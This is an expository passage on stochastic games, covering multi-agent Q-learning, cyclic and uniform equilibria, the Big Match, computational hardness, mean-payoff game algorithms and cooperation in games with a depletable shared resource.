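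The challengers are the most informative test, since each had a million steps to find a weakness in a fixed opponent. Neither Q-learner scored a goal against its challenger. Q-learning normally ends with one preferred action in each state, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q players randomised, so they could still score. Because the game is symmetric, an optimal player would break even against any challenger. The minimax-Q players did not, so they had not finished learning after a million steps.

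The win rates exaggerate the difference between the methods, however, because they leave out draws. The Q-learner trained against itself never scored against its challenger, but it conceded only 1,200 goals in 100,000 steps. The two minimax-Q players won some games but lost more, and finished 1,290 and 1,100 goals behind their challengers. By goal difference, the self-trained Q-learner did about as well as they did. The Q-learner trained against a random opponent finished 5,500 goals behind.

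Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári supplied one two years later. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman acknowledges several criticisms of the experiment, including that freezing the players is artificial because a Q-learner that kept learning could change its attack as soon as someone began to block it. He replies that it is reasonable to want a finished strategy that is hard to exploit. He had also warned in the original paper that an opponent could lead a continually adapting learner into a poor policy and then take advantage of it. The optimizer does this to mean-based learners in the earlier section on no-regret learning.

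A more serious criticism is that the opponent influences what the learner sees. An uncooperative opponent may keep play within a small part of the field, and the learner can then do very badly elsewhere. R-Max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, deals with this by building a model of the game and assuming that unfamiliar situations give the maximum reward, which leads the learner to explore them. The number of poor choices R-Max makes over its lifetime is limited and grows polynomially with the size of the game.

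### When interests are not opposed

Most stochastic games are not zero-sum. Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved in 1964 that these games still have a stationary Nash equilibrium when payoffs are discounted. No player can gain by deviating from it, even to a strategy that uses the full history of play.

Their result comes from a fixed-point theorem, not a contraction. Hansen and Nie explain the argument using a procedure that takes state values and strategies and returns updated values, along with the strategies that are best for one step given the old values. The stationary equilibria are exactly the combinations of values and strategies that this procedure can return unchanged. The theorem guarantees that at least one exists, but repeating the procedure need not lead to one.

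Shapley's argument fails for general payoff tables because they can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the earlier stag hunt, one equilibrium gives each player 4 and another gives each player 2. Even when a table has only one equilibrium, a tiny change in the table can make a player switch actions, which may greatly change the other player's payoff.

Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998, nevertheless follows minimax-Q as closely as possible. Each agent keeps a table of estimates for every player and updates player i's estimate by

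Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1−α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [rᵢ + γ · Nashᵢ(s′)],

where a is now the combination of everybody's actions and Nashᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the table for the next state. This requires agents to observe one another's payoffs as well as their actions. If a table has several equilibria, they must also all select the same one.

The convergence proof needs much stronger assumptions. Either every table that arises during learning must have an outcome that gives all players their highest possible payoff, or every table must have an equilibrium in which no player would lose if the others deviated. The prisoner's dilemma meets the second condition, because a player who defects gains if the other switches to cooperation. Nash-Q therefore learns mutual defection in this game if the state does not include past actions.

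Many simple games meet neither condition. For example, two friends may want to meet but prefer different cafés, so that each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. No outcome is best for both, and in every equilibrium a player can lose if the other deviates. Looking at the game alone isn't enough to check the conditions, because they also apply to every intermediate table.

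Nash-Q sometimes works in practice without these guarantees. In *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) report that Nash-Q and a related method based on correlated equilibrium converged to stationary equilibria on a set of test games.

### Two games with the same action values

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, found a problem that better convergence would not solve. In their example, player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 acts in state 2. The player who acts can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other one. The discount factor is γ = 3/4. The second column of the table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first.

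| Move | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs | Action values in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in the original game. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send and collect 3 a round from then on. If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, because the game will come straight back with a payoff of 3. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 does better to keep, and then player 2 should also keep. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

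It is surprising that the players must randomise, because they take turns and always know the state. A player in a zero-sum game with alternating moves never needs to randomise.

The last column gives each player's discounted sum after a move, assuming equilibrium play from then on. Each player gets 4 from either keeping or sending, so these values are consistent with any probabilities of the two moves. The modified game has the same action values, but in its unique stationary equilibrium both players send with probability 1/2. A learner that derives its strategy from action values alone therefore can't find the equilibrium in both games, even if its estimates are perfect.

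Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type with a unique stationary equilibrium has such a partner. They suggest that a learner might avoid the problem by also keeping state values, but they knew of no algorithm that did.

### Equilibria that follow a timetable

Value iteration on the original game, starting from zeros, never settles on a stationary equilibrium. Its recommendations soon begin to repeat every five updates. Value iteration works backward from the end of the game, so players have to follow the recommendations in reverse order, which gives this timetable:

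| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, in state 1 | send | send | keep | keep | keep |
| Player 2, in state 2 | send | keep | keep | keep | send |

If play starts in state 1 in round 1, player 1 sends, player 2 keeps for three rounds and then sends the game back, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle, the payoffs are 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 for player 1 and 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 for player 2. The discounted sums are 6.82 and 6.21, compared with 4 and 5.33 from the same state in the stationary equilibrium. Neither player can gain by departing from the timetable in any state or round, so it is what Zinkevich and colleagues call a cyclic equilibrium.

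Players in a cyclic equilibrium need a shared clock but no memory of one another's behaviour. If player 2 keeps the game when scheduled to send it back, player 1 does not retaliate as a tit-for-tat player would.

Zinkevich and colleagues also tried value iteration on thousands of randomly generated games with alternating moves, two to five states and two to ten actions. It reached a stationary equilibrium in most of them and a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99%. They then tested eight versions of value iteration on games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions. In 26% of these games, none of the versions reached a stationary equilibrium. One version found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

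### The difficulty of finding a stationary equilibrium

Results on computational complexity suggest that no algorithm for finding stationary equilibria is both fast and reliable in every game. The problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution that can be found by following a path through a network, though the path may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-round game with two players is equally hard. Since a stochastic game with one state contains that problem, stationary Nash equilibria must be at least as hard to find.

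In one-round games, players can avoid this difficulty by aiming instead for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device coordinates them. Linear programming finds one efficiently. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that this relaxation does not help with stationary play, because finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns and γ = 1/2.

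This is because the players alternate moves. When only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to coordinate there, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem remains hard for a large class of games in which players act simultaneously and correlation is useful. In these games, one player alone controls the transitions, but both players' actions affect the payoffs. The problem is PPAD-hard even with two actions per player, and the coarse correlated equilibria need not reduce to Nash equilibria. It becomes easy if the player who controls the transitions has no influence on the payoffs.

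Both hardness results are unconditional if the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state. If the conditions need to hold only on average over the starting states, the proofs for a fixed level of accuracy rely on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that an OpenAI preprint reports a proof of this conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced a proof of the original, stronger form, but keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis.

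Hansen and Nie showed that the exact problem for two players who take turns is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. These games always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Hansen and Nie also constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium uses irrational probabilities.

These results concern the worst case, so they are consistent with the success of value iteration on most random games. They also concern quite precise equilibria. Hansen and Nie's proof for two players covers equilibria in which no player can gain more than about 0.0006 by deviating, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. It does not rule out a fast algorithm for rougher approximations, which might be good enough for many purposes.

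### Letting play depend on time or history

The problem becomes much easier if the players may act differently when they return to the same state. The simplest method is to choose a distant cutoff round and work backward from it, solving one table per state and round for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Rounds beyond the cutoff hardly matter because of discounting. Daskalakis and colleagues use a cutoff of ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) rounds for an error of ε, which is about 46 rounds for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The resulting strategies depend on both the state and the round number, as in a cyclic equilibrium.

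This calculation requires knowing the game's payoffs and transitions. For agents that must learn them, Daskalakis and colleagues developed SPoCMAR, which finds strategies of the same kind. The amount of experience it needs grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas earlier methods with this type of output needed exponentially more. But the agents must share a source of random numbers.

V-learning, which several groups developed around 2021, produces strategies that depend on the history. During training, each agent runs a no-regret method in every state and records the mixtures of actions it used. To play the final strategy, the agents jointly draw a random training episode in which they visited the current state, and each uses its mixture from that episode. For the next move, they draw from the episodes that came before the one they just drew. The agents can therefore behave differently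 on two visits to the same state, depending on the earlier draws.

The agents thus learn separately but have to coordinate when they play. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, also point out that V-learning gives no guarantee about regret during training. They study agents that learn only from their own feedback and never share random numbers or see one another's strategies. In normal-form games, such no-regret learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium on average. The argument for this fails in stochastic games, because a player who changed strategy would visit different states, and how often each state occurs also depends on the other learners' changing strategies.

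Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a positive result and a limit. The limit is that, for every fixed γ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always reach high accuracy if the equilibrium has to be a mixture of a limited number of strategy combinations, as it is when independent learners average their play. The proof assumes that PPAD problems require nearly exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported algorithms for the logical problem 3-SAT that are faster than a similar assumption allows. Deng, Li and colleagues note that the reported speedups do not directly contradict the assumption about PPAD.

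The positive result is an algorithm whose error after T episodes of H rounds each shrinks at least as fast as T^(−3/(3H+1)), up to a constant. This guarantee is weak for long episodes. For H = 10, halving the bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. Discounting keeps the episodes short enough for the total time to be quasi-polynomial, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues say this appears to be the first guarantee of its kind for such agents in unrestricted discounted games.

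None of these learning methods is designed to find the best equilibrium. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) presents algorithms for computing optimal correlated equilibria, and notes that the best outcomes often require tactics such as tit-for-tat, which stationary strategies cannot implement.

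## The Big Match: when long-run average payoff requires memory

In a discounted zero-sum game, Shapley's method gives each player an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. If the players care about the long-run average payoff instead, such a strategy may guarantee nothing. The standard example is the Big Match, a guessing game that Dean Gillette published in 1957 and David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968.

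### The rules

In each round, player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice. A correct prediction earns player 1 one point at player 2's expense, and a wrong one earns nothing. Play continues as long as player 1 predicts 0. The first time player 1 predicts 1, that round's payoff repeats in every later round.

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | 1, play continues | 0, play continues |
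| **Player 1 predicts 1** | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Player 1 wants to freeze the game in a round when player 2 picks 1. Player 2 can prevent this by always picking 0, but then player 1 can earn a point every round by always predicting 0.

Player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to 1/2, with or without discounting, simply by tossing a fair coin in every round. If player 1 ever predicts 1, that prediction has a probability of 1/2 of being right. If player 1 always predicts 0, half of the predictions are right in the long run. It is much harder to determine whether player 1 can guarantee 1/2.

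### The discounted game

With discounting, player 1 can. Let v be the normalised discounted value of the game, and let x be the probability that player 1 predicts 1. Player 1 should choose x so that both of player 2's choices lead to the same expected payoff:

(1−x)(1−γ+γv) = (1−x)γv + x, which gives x = (1−γ)/(2−γ).

Substituting this x into either side gives v = 1/2 for every γ. The probability of the final prediction is about 0.09 at γ = 0.9, 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999, so a more patient player waits longer before freezing the game.

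### The same strategies under the average

Suppose player 1 uses the strategy for γ = 0.99, which predicts 1 with probability 1/101 in each round. The table gives player 1's expected average payoff over games of different lengths.

| Rounds | Player 2 always picks 0 | Player 2 always picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Against an opponent who always picks 0, player 1 collects points until the first prediction of 1, which is wrong and prevents player 1 from scoring again. The expected number of points before that is 1/(1−γ), or 100 here. Raising γ to 0.999 increases it to 1,000, but the average payoff over an infinite game is still 0.

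No stationary strategy guarantees player 1 a long-run average above 0. If x, the probability of predicting 1 at each stage, is above 0, player 1 will eventually predict 1, and player 2 can make that prediction wrong by always picking 0. If x is 0, player 2 can always pick 1. The discounted value stays at 1/2 as γ approaches 1, but the strategies that guarantee it approach "always predict 0", which guarantees a long-run average of only 0.

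Player 1 cannot solve the problem by varying x according to a timetable. For any timetable, there is a round after which the overall chance that player 1 first predicts 1 is below, say, 1%. Player 2 can pick 0 up to that round and 1 from then on. If player 1 has predicted 1 by then, the prediction was wrong. If not, player 1 will keep predicting 0 and being wrong unless a prediction of 1 comes later, which has an overall chance below 1%. Player 1's expected long-run average payoff is therefore at most 0.01.

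### A strategy that follows the score

Blackwell and Ferguson's solution makes the probability of predicting 1 depend on what player 2 has done so far. Player 1 keeps a count c, which starts at some whole number N. The count rises by 1 whenever player 2 picks 0 and falls by 1 whenever player 2 picks 1. In each round, player 1 predicts 1 with probability

1/(c+1)².

Up to that point player 1 has only predicted 0, so a high count means those predictions have mostly been correct. With N = 10, player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/121 in the first round. If player 2 then picks 0 twenty times, this probability falls to 1/961. If player 2 picks 1 ten times instead, the count reaches 0 and player 1 predicts 1 for certain.

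To see what this guarantees, let g(c) = c/(2(c+1)). If player 2 picks 0, the game freezes at 0 with probability 1/(c+1)², and otherwise the count rises to c+1. If player 2 picks 1, the game freezes at 1 with the same probability, and otherwise the count falls to c−1. For any count of at least 1,

[1 − 1/(c+1)²] · g(c+1) = g(c),
1/(c+1)² + [1 − 1/(c+1)²] · g(c−1) = g(c).

When the count is above 0, the expected value of g after a round equals its value before the round, whichever number player 2 picks. Here the value of g for a frozen game is the game's final result. When the count is 0, the game freezes for certain, and the result is at least g(0) = 0. If the game never freezes, the number of times player 2 has picked 1 never exceeds the number of times they have picked 0 by more than N. Player 1's long-run average is then at least 1/2, and g is always below 1/2. Player 1's expected average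 is therefore at least the starting value g(N) = N/(2(N+1)), which is 0.25 for N = 1, 0.455 for N = 10 and 0.495 for N = 100.

The next table compares long-run averages for three strategies of player 1.

| Player 2's behaviour | Optimal strategy for γ = 0.9 | Always predict 0 | Blackwell and Ferguson, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 in turn | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
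| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against an opponent who alternates, the first two strategies do slightly better than the third, but for each of them there is an opponent who can hold its payoff to 0. The third strategy never does worse than it does against the alternating opponent.

No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2. If player 1 might ever predict 1, some sequence of choices by player 2 leads to the earliest round in which this can happen, and player 1 predicts 1 in that round with some probability x > 0. Player 2 can follow that sequence, pick 0 in that round and toss a fair coin in every later round. Player 1's expected payoff is then x · 0 + (1−x) · 1/2, which is less than 1/2. If player 1 never predicts 1, the strategy guarantees nothing, as before. So 1/2 is the value only in the sense that player 1 can guarantee a payoff as close to it as desired.

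Getting closer takes time. With N = 100, an opponent who always picks 1 has a 93% chance of keeping player 1 at zero for the first 90 rounds. Those 90 rounds don't affect the average over an infinite game, but they matter in a game of 200 rounds.

The count can grow without limit, but player 1 doesn't need to store it. In 2018 Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Abraham Neyman showed that player 1 can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 with a clock and two memory states. Neither a clock alone nor finite memory without a clock guarantees player 1 more than 0.

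### One decision-maker

The difficulty disappears when there is no opponent. In 1962 Blackwell proved that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is optimal for all γ above some threshold. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also has the highest possible long-run average payoff.

The reason is that a single decision-maker never needs to randomise, so only finitely many stationary policies matter. The discounted payoff of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Any two of these ratios either coincide or cross a finite number of times, so the ranking of the policies stays the same above the last crossing. For example, of the two payoff streams in the first section, the one with the higher average is also better for every γ above a single threshold. In the Big Match, by contrast, player 1 has to randomise, and the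 best probability changes whenever γ does.

This matters for agents that researchers train with a discount factor γ but judge by average reward. For a single agent in a fixed environment, a high enough γ removes the mismatch, though the threshold depends on the environment. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 per round and be able to raise it permanently to 2 by first going 1,000 rounds without reward. It will do so only if γ is above 0.9993, so with γ = 0.99 it will learn to keep the reward of 1.

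Against an opponent, there may be no γ high enough to make the optimal discounted policy good for long-run average payoff. A minimax-Q learner that plays the Big Match with γ = 0.9 should learn to predict 1 with probability 1/11, which is optimal for the discounted game. An opponent who always picks 0 would then limit it to about ten points in the whole game. Training for longer would not help, because the learner's policy depends only on the state, and the state is the same in every round until the game freezes. The learner would need some record of the score as an input.

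Many games do not have this problem. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, identifies two kinds of zero-sum game in which memoryless strategies are good enough for very patient players. In one, the players move in turn and see everything. In the other, called irreducible, play keeps returning to every state whatever stationary strategies the players use. The Big Match is neither kind, because its players move simultaneously and one of the moves is irreversible.

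### Every zero-sum game has a long-run value

The Big Match has a value under the long-run average payoff even though player 1 has no optimal strategy. For many years nobody knew whether every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has such a value. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg made major progress in 1976 by showing that, for γ close to 1, the discounted values and a suitable choice of optimal stationary strategies can be written as series in fractional powers of 1−γ, so both converge as γ approaches 1.

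A well-known game shows where the fractional powers come from. Player 1 is hiding behind a wall and wants to run home, and player 2 has one snowball. In each round player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 waits or throws. Running while player 2 throws earns 0 forever. Running while player 2 waits earns 1 forever, and so does hiding while player 2 throws, because the snowball is gone. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, player 1 gets 0 and they play again. The value is

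1/(1 + √(1−γ)),

and player 1 runs with probability √(1−γ)/(1 + √(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.909 and player 1 runs one time in eleven. At γ = 0.9999 the value is 0.990 and player 1 runs one time in 101.

Here player 1 can get an average payoff close to the limit of 1 without memory, by running with a small fixed probability. So the convergence of the discounted values isn't enough to tell whether players need memory. It also doesn't prove that the average game has a value, since the strategies that are optimal under discounting may fail in the limit, as they do in the Big Match.

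Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that for every ε above 0, each player has a single strategy that secures the limit of the discounted values to within ε, both in the infinite game and in every finite game beyond a certain length. Theorists call this limit the uniform value. The same strategies are nearly optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so a patient player does not need to know γ or the length of the game.

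Mertens and Neyman's strategies generalise the one for the Big Match. A player keeps a running score, which rises when payoffs exceed the value of the current state and falls when they do not. For a block of rounds, the player uses the optimal stationary strategy for some discount factor, then updates the score and picks a new discount factor, which is closer to 1 when the score is high.

Blackwell and Ferguson's rule fits this description closely. Predicting 1 with probability 1/(c+1)² is optimal in the discounted Big Match when

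γ = 1 − 1/(c(c+2)).

This is 0.875 when the count is 2, 0.992 when it is 10 and 0.998 when it is 20. Player 1 acts more patiently when ahead and less patiently when behind. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) notes that players must be able to observe past payoffs for this theorem to hold, whereas in a discounted game they can ignore them.

Attia and Oliu-Barton also found a direct way to calculate the value. They test a guess z by building a table with a row for each non-random stationary strategy of player 1 and a column for each one of player 2. With a common factor removed, the table for the Big Match is:

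| | Player 2 always picks 0 | Player 2 always picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 always predicts 0** | (1−γ)(1−z) | −(1−γ)z |
| **Player 1 always predicts 1** | −z | 1−z |

As a one-round game, this table has the value (1−γ)(1−2z)/(2−γ), which is zero only at z = 1/2, so the discounted value is 1/2. Dividing by 1−γ and letting γ go to 1 gives 1−2z. This is positive for guesses below 1/2 and negative for guesses above it, so the uniform value is also 1/2. The same test works in any finite zero-sum game, but the number of rows and columns grows exponentially with the number of states.

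#### Players who are unsure of their own patience

Neyman's 2026 paper gives the theorem a more practical interpretation. People and organisations seldom know their discount factor exactly, and members of a government or company may disagree about it. In the Big Match, a player 1 who uses the strategy for γ = 0.99 when the true discount factor is 0.999 can get as little as 0.09, although 0.5 is available.

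Neyman proves that in every finite zero-sum game, each player has strategies that remain nearly optimal across a small range of time preferences. He compares preferences by the weight they give to individual rounds. The discount factors γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 are close by this measure because their weights on any round differ by at most 0.009, and the preferences of all very patient players are similarly close. A strategy that suits all of these players may need to depend on the history of play.

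This appears to conflict with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs, which implies that a player should act the same way in a given state whatever happened earlier. Neyman explains that a player who must satisfy several time preferences at once has a reason to consider earlier rounds. If the game so far has gone well under some of those preferences, the player can use later rounds to protect the payoff under the others.

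### When the players' interests are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, the corresponding idea is a uniform equilibrium payoff. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) defines it as a list of payoffs, one per player, such that for every ε > 0 there is one set of strategies that gives payoffs within ε of the list in all sufficiently long games, and from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

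In a repeated game, such payoffs always exist because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game forever, and by the average-payoff folk theorem there are usually many more. The repetition argument does not work with several states. Fink's theorem gives a stationary equilibrium for each γ below 1, but the limit of those equilibria as γ approaches 1 may not be an equilibrium under the average payoff, as happens with player 1's strategy in the Big Match.

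Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. In his construction, as Flesch and Solan (2022) describe it in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, both players follow almost stationary strategies, and each checks statistically whether the other's actions occur with the right frequencies. A player who detects a deviation switches to a punishment strategy of the kind Mertens and Neyman constructed for zero-sum games.

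Even simple games can behave differently when they have three players. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze published an example in 1997. In each round, every player chooses whether to quit, and everyone gets 0 until someone quits. If one player quits alone, then in each round from then on that player gets 1, the next player in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. If several quit together, none of them gets more than 1.

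No stationary strategies form even an approximate equilibrium in this game. In one equilibrium, the players take turns quitting with probability 1/2, starting with player 1 in the first round, then player 2 in the second, player 3 in the third, and so on. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. Player 1 has no reason to change, because quitting in the first round and letting the turn pass both give an average of 1. Like the cyclic equilibria in the previous section, this one requires a shared clock.

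One of the main open problems in game theory is whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Neyman's paper, dated July 2026, still lists it as unsolved. Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that three-player games have such a payoff if there is only one state in which play can continue.

Solan and Vieille's 2025 result allows any number of players but requires payoffs to be 0 until the game ends and positive afterwards. It also requires every connected group of action combinations that keep the game going to include at least one with a joint exit, which is a way to end the game that works only if two or more players deviate together. Their companion paper removes this requirement, and the restriction to a single continuing state, by letting the players observe public random signals.

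With a stronger form of coordination, in which a mediator can send each player private recommendations in every round, every finite game has approximate equilibria that hold up over all long horizons. Neyman shows that these equilibria can also be chosen to change only gradually with the players' time preferences.

### Mean-payoff games

Zero-sum games with alternating moves and no chance events are far simpler to play for long-run average payoff, but computer scientists have found it surprisingly hard to compute the best strategies. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the arrows of a finite network. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow. Every arrow carries a number, and one player tries to maximise the long-run average of these numbers while the other tries to minimise it.

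In a network with two positions, A and B, the maximiser chooses at A whether to stay for a payoff of 1 or move to B for 5. At B, the minimiser can stay for 2 or return to A for 0. If the maximiser always moves and the minimiser always returns, the average is 2.5, so the minimiser does better by staying at B. The value is therefore 2 from either position.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026) recount in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that both players have optimal strategies that always choose the same arrow at a given position, with no memory or randomness. When both use such strategies, the token ends up going round a loop, and the outcome is the average of the numbers on that loop. They also note that if one player's strategy is known, an algorithm can find the best reply in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

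A proposed solution is therefore easy to check. But a network in which each of 100 positions has two arrows allows 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of memoryless strategies, and nobody has found a polynomial-time way to find the right ones. Dorfman and Zwick call this one of the simplest problems with this status. Earlier algorithms either were fast only when the payoffs were small whole numbers, or were randomised and took much longer than polynomial time.

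In a discounted game with alternating moves, someone who knows the value of every position can find the best moves directly from those values, as in Shapley's method. This fails when payoffs are averaged. In the example above, A and B both have the value 2, so one cannot tell from the values alone whether the maximiser should stay at A or leave. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies from the values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game from scratch, even for someone who also knows an optimal strategy for one of the two players.

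#### The algorithms of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model (Fortnow, *Open No More*, October 7, 2026). They include algorithms that solve mean-payoff games in quasipolynomial time, which typically means a running time like n^(log n) for an input of size n. With logarithms to base 2 and n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Neither is practical, but the gap widens rapidly as n grows. Another manuscript covers games with alternating moves and chance events.

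In the same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached quasipolynomial time with a different method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*. Their algorithm finds the fixed point of any $\ell_\infty$ contraction, including Shapley's update. Repeating the update instead can take nearly seven million steps to reduce the error a thousandfold when γ = 0.999999.

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm instead starts with a box that contains the unknown values, with one dimension for each state. In each step it moves one of the two faces inward in every dimension, which shortens every side by an eighth. After 52 steps, each side is less than a thousandth of its original length, whatever γ is. The difficult part is deciding which face can move without cutting off the solution. The algorithm decides by solving smaller problems, each with half of the dimensions, and combining many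 weak answers by majority vote.

The method uses known reductions to solve mean-payoff games exactly, with or without chance events. It also approximates the values of Shapley's discounted games with simultaneous moves, even when γ is very close to 1.

These results leave open whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) shows that small random changes to the payoffs make even the hard cases solvable in expected polynomial time. Its algorithm looks for a Blackwell-optimal strategy, which in these games is also optimal for the average payoff.

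Games such as the Big Match, which combine simultaneous moves with an average payoff, remain harder to solve. Solving a discounted game with γ close to 1 can approximate their values, but γ may have to be extremely close to 1. The snowball game needs γ = 0.9999 to come within 0.01 of its limit, and in games with many states, writing γ down may take exponentially many digits. An algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time in the length of its input is then no longer fast relative to the size of the original game.

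## Sharing a resource that can be depleted

In the Big Match, the state stays the same until the game freezes, so a player who looks only at the state cannot tell what the players did in earlier rounds. The state of a shared resource often depends more on past play. For example, the stock of fish in a lake depends on how much everyone has caught so far, so players who react only to the stock are also reacting to past catches.

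### A state that records defection

Suppose two players start in a rich state, where they play the usual prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, they stay there. If either defects, they move permanently to a poor state, where each gets 1 per round whatever they do. Cooperating whenever the state is rich is a stationary strategy, but a player who defects against it loses as much as against grim trigger, so cooperation is again a best response when γ ≥ 1/2. The environment now imposes the punishment, and the threat is credible because neither player has to choose to carry it out.

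If the poor state pays p per round instead of 1, the threshold for γ becomes 2/(5−p). At p = 0 it falls to 2/5, so the players can sustain cooperation at values of γ where no strategy could sustain it in the ordinary repeated game. At p = 2 it rises to 2/3, because the players lose less by entering the poor state.

Mutual defection in the rich state is also an equilibrium. If the other player is about to defect, the rich state will be lost anyway, and cooperating only lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0. Suppose γ = 0.9, the poor state pays 0, and the partner cooperates with probability x whenever the state is rich. Cooperating throughout is worth 3x/(1−0.9x) and defecting is worth 1 + 4x, so cooperating is better only if x exceeds about 0.54. Two independent learners who start by cooperating with probability 1/2 are just below that level and will drift towards defection, even though γ is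 far above 2/5.

The state also records that somebody defected but not who, so the punishment falls on everyone. In this example the punishment never ends, so a single mistake is enough to ruin both players.

### Evolution with a changing environment

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) studies environments that can recover. In its main two-player example, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player a benefit of 2 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor state. The players are in the rich state if both cooperated in the previous round, and in the poor state otherwise.

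In a simulation, a population of 100 players used memory-one strategies that also took the current state into account. Such a strategy specifies a move for each of the two states after each of the four possible outcomes, so there are 256 strategies without randomisation. Players made the wrong move one time in a thousand. They tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. The population soon reached almost full cooperation, but there was little cooperation when the players stayed in the rich state or the poor state throughout.

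The reason is easiest to see with win-stay lose-shift. Under this strategy, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes. The table shows what the player who defected first gains and loses.

| | Always rich | Always poor | Changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss in the next round | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Loss in the round after that | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

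The last loss arises because the players resume cooperating in the poor state, where cooperation earns each of them 0.2 instead of 1. With benefits b₁ and b₂ and a cost of c, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium for very patient players if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. In a game with a constant benefit b, the condition is b ≥ 2c, which is harder to meet.

Hilbe and colleagues also compared all eight rules under which the number of cooperators in one round fully determines the next state. Cooperation evolved only under the two rules in which mutual cooperation leads to the rich state and mutual defection leads to the poor one. If mutual defection restored the rich state, the players would resume cooperation there and the extra loss of 0.8 would disappear. The state that follows a single defection makes no difference, because both players then defect and get 0 in either state.

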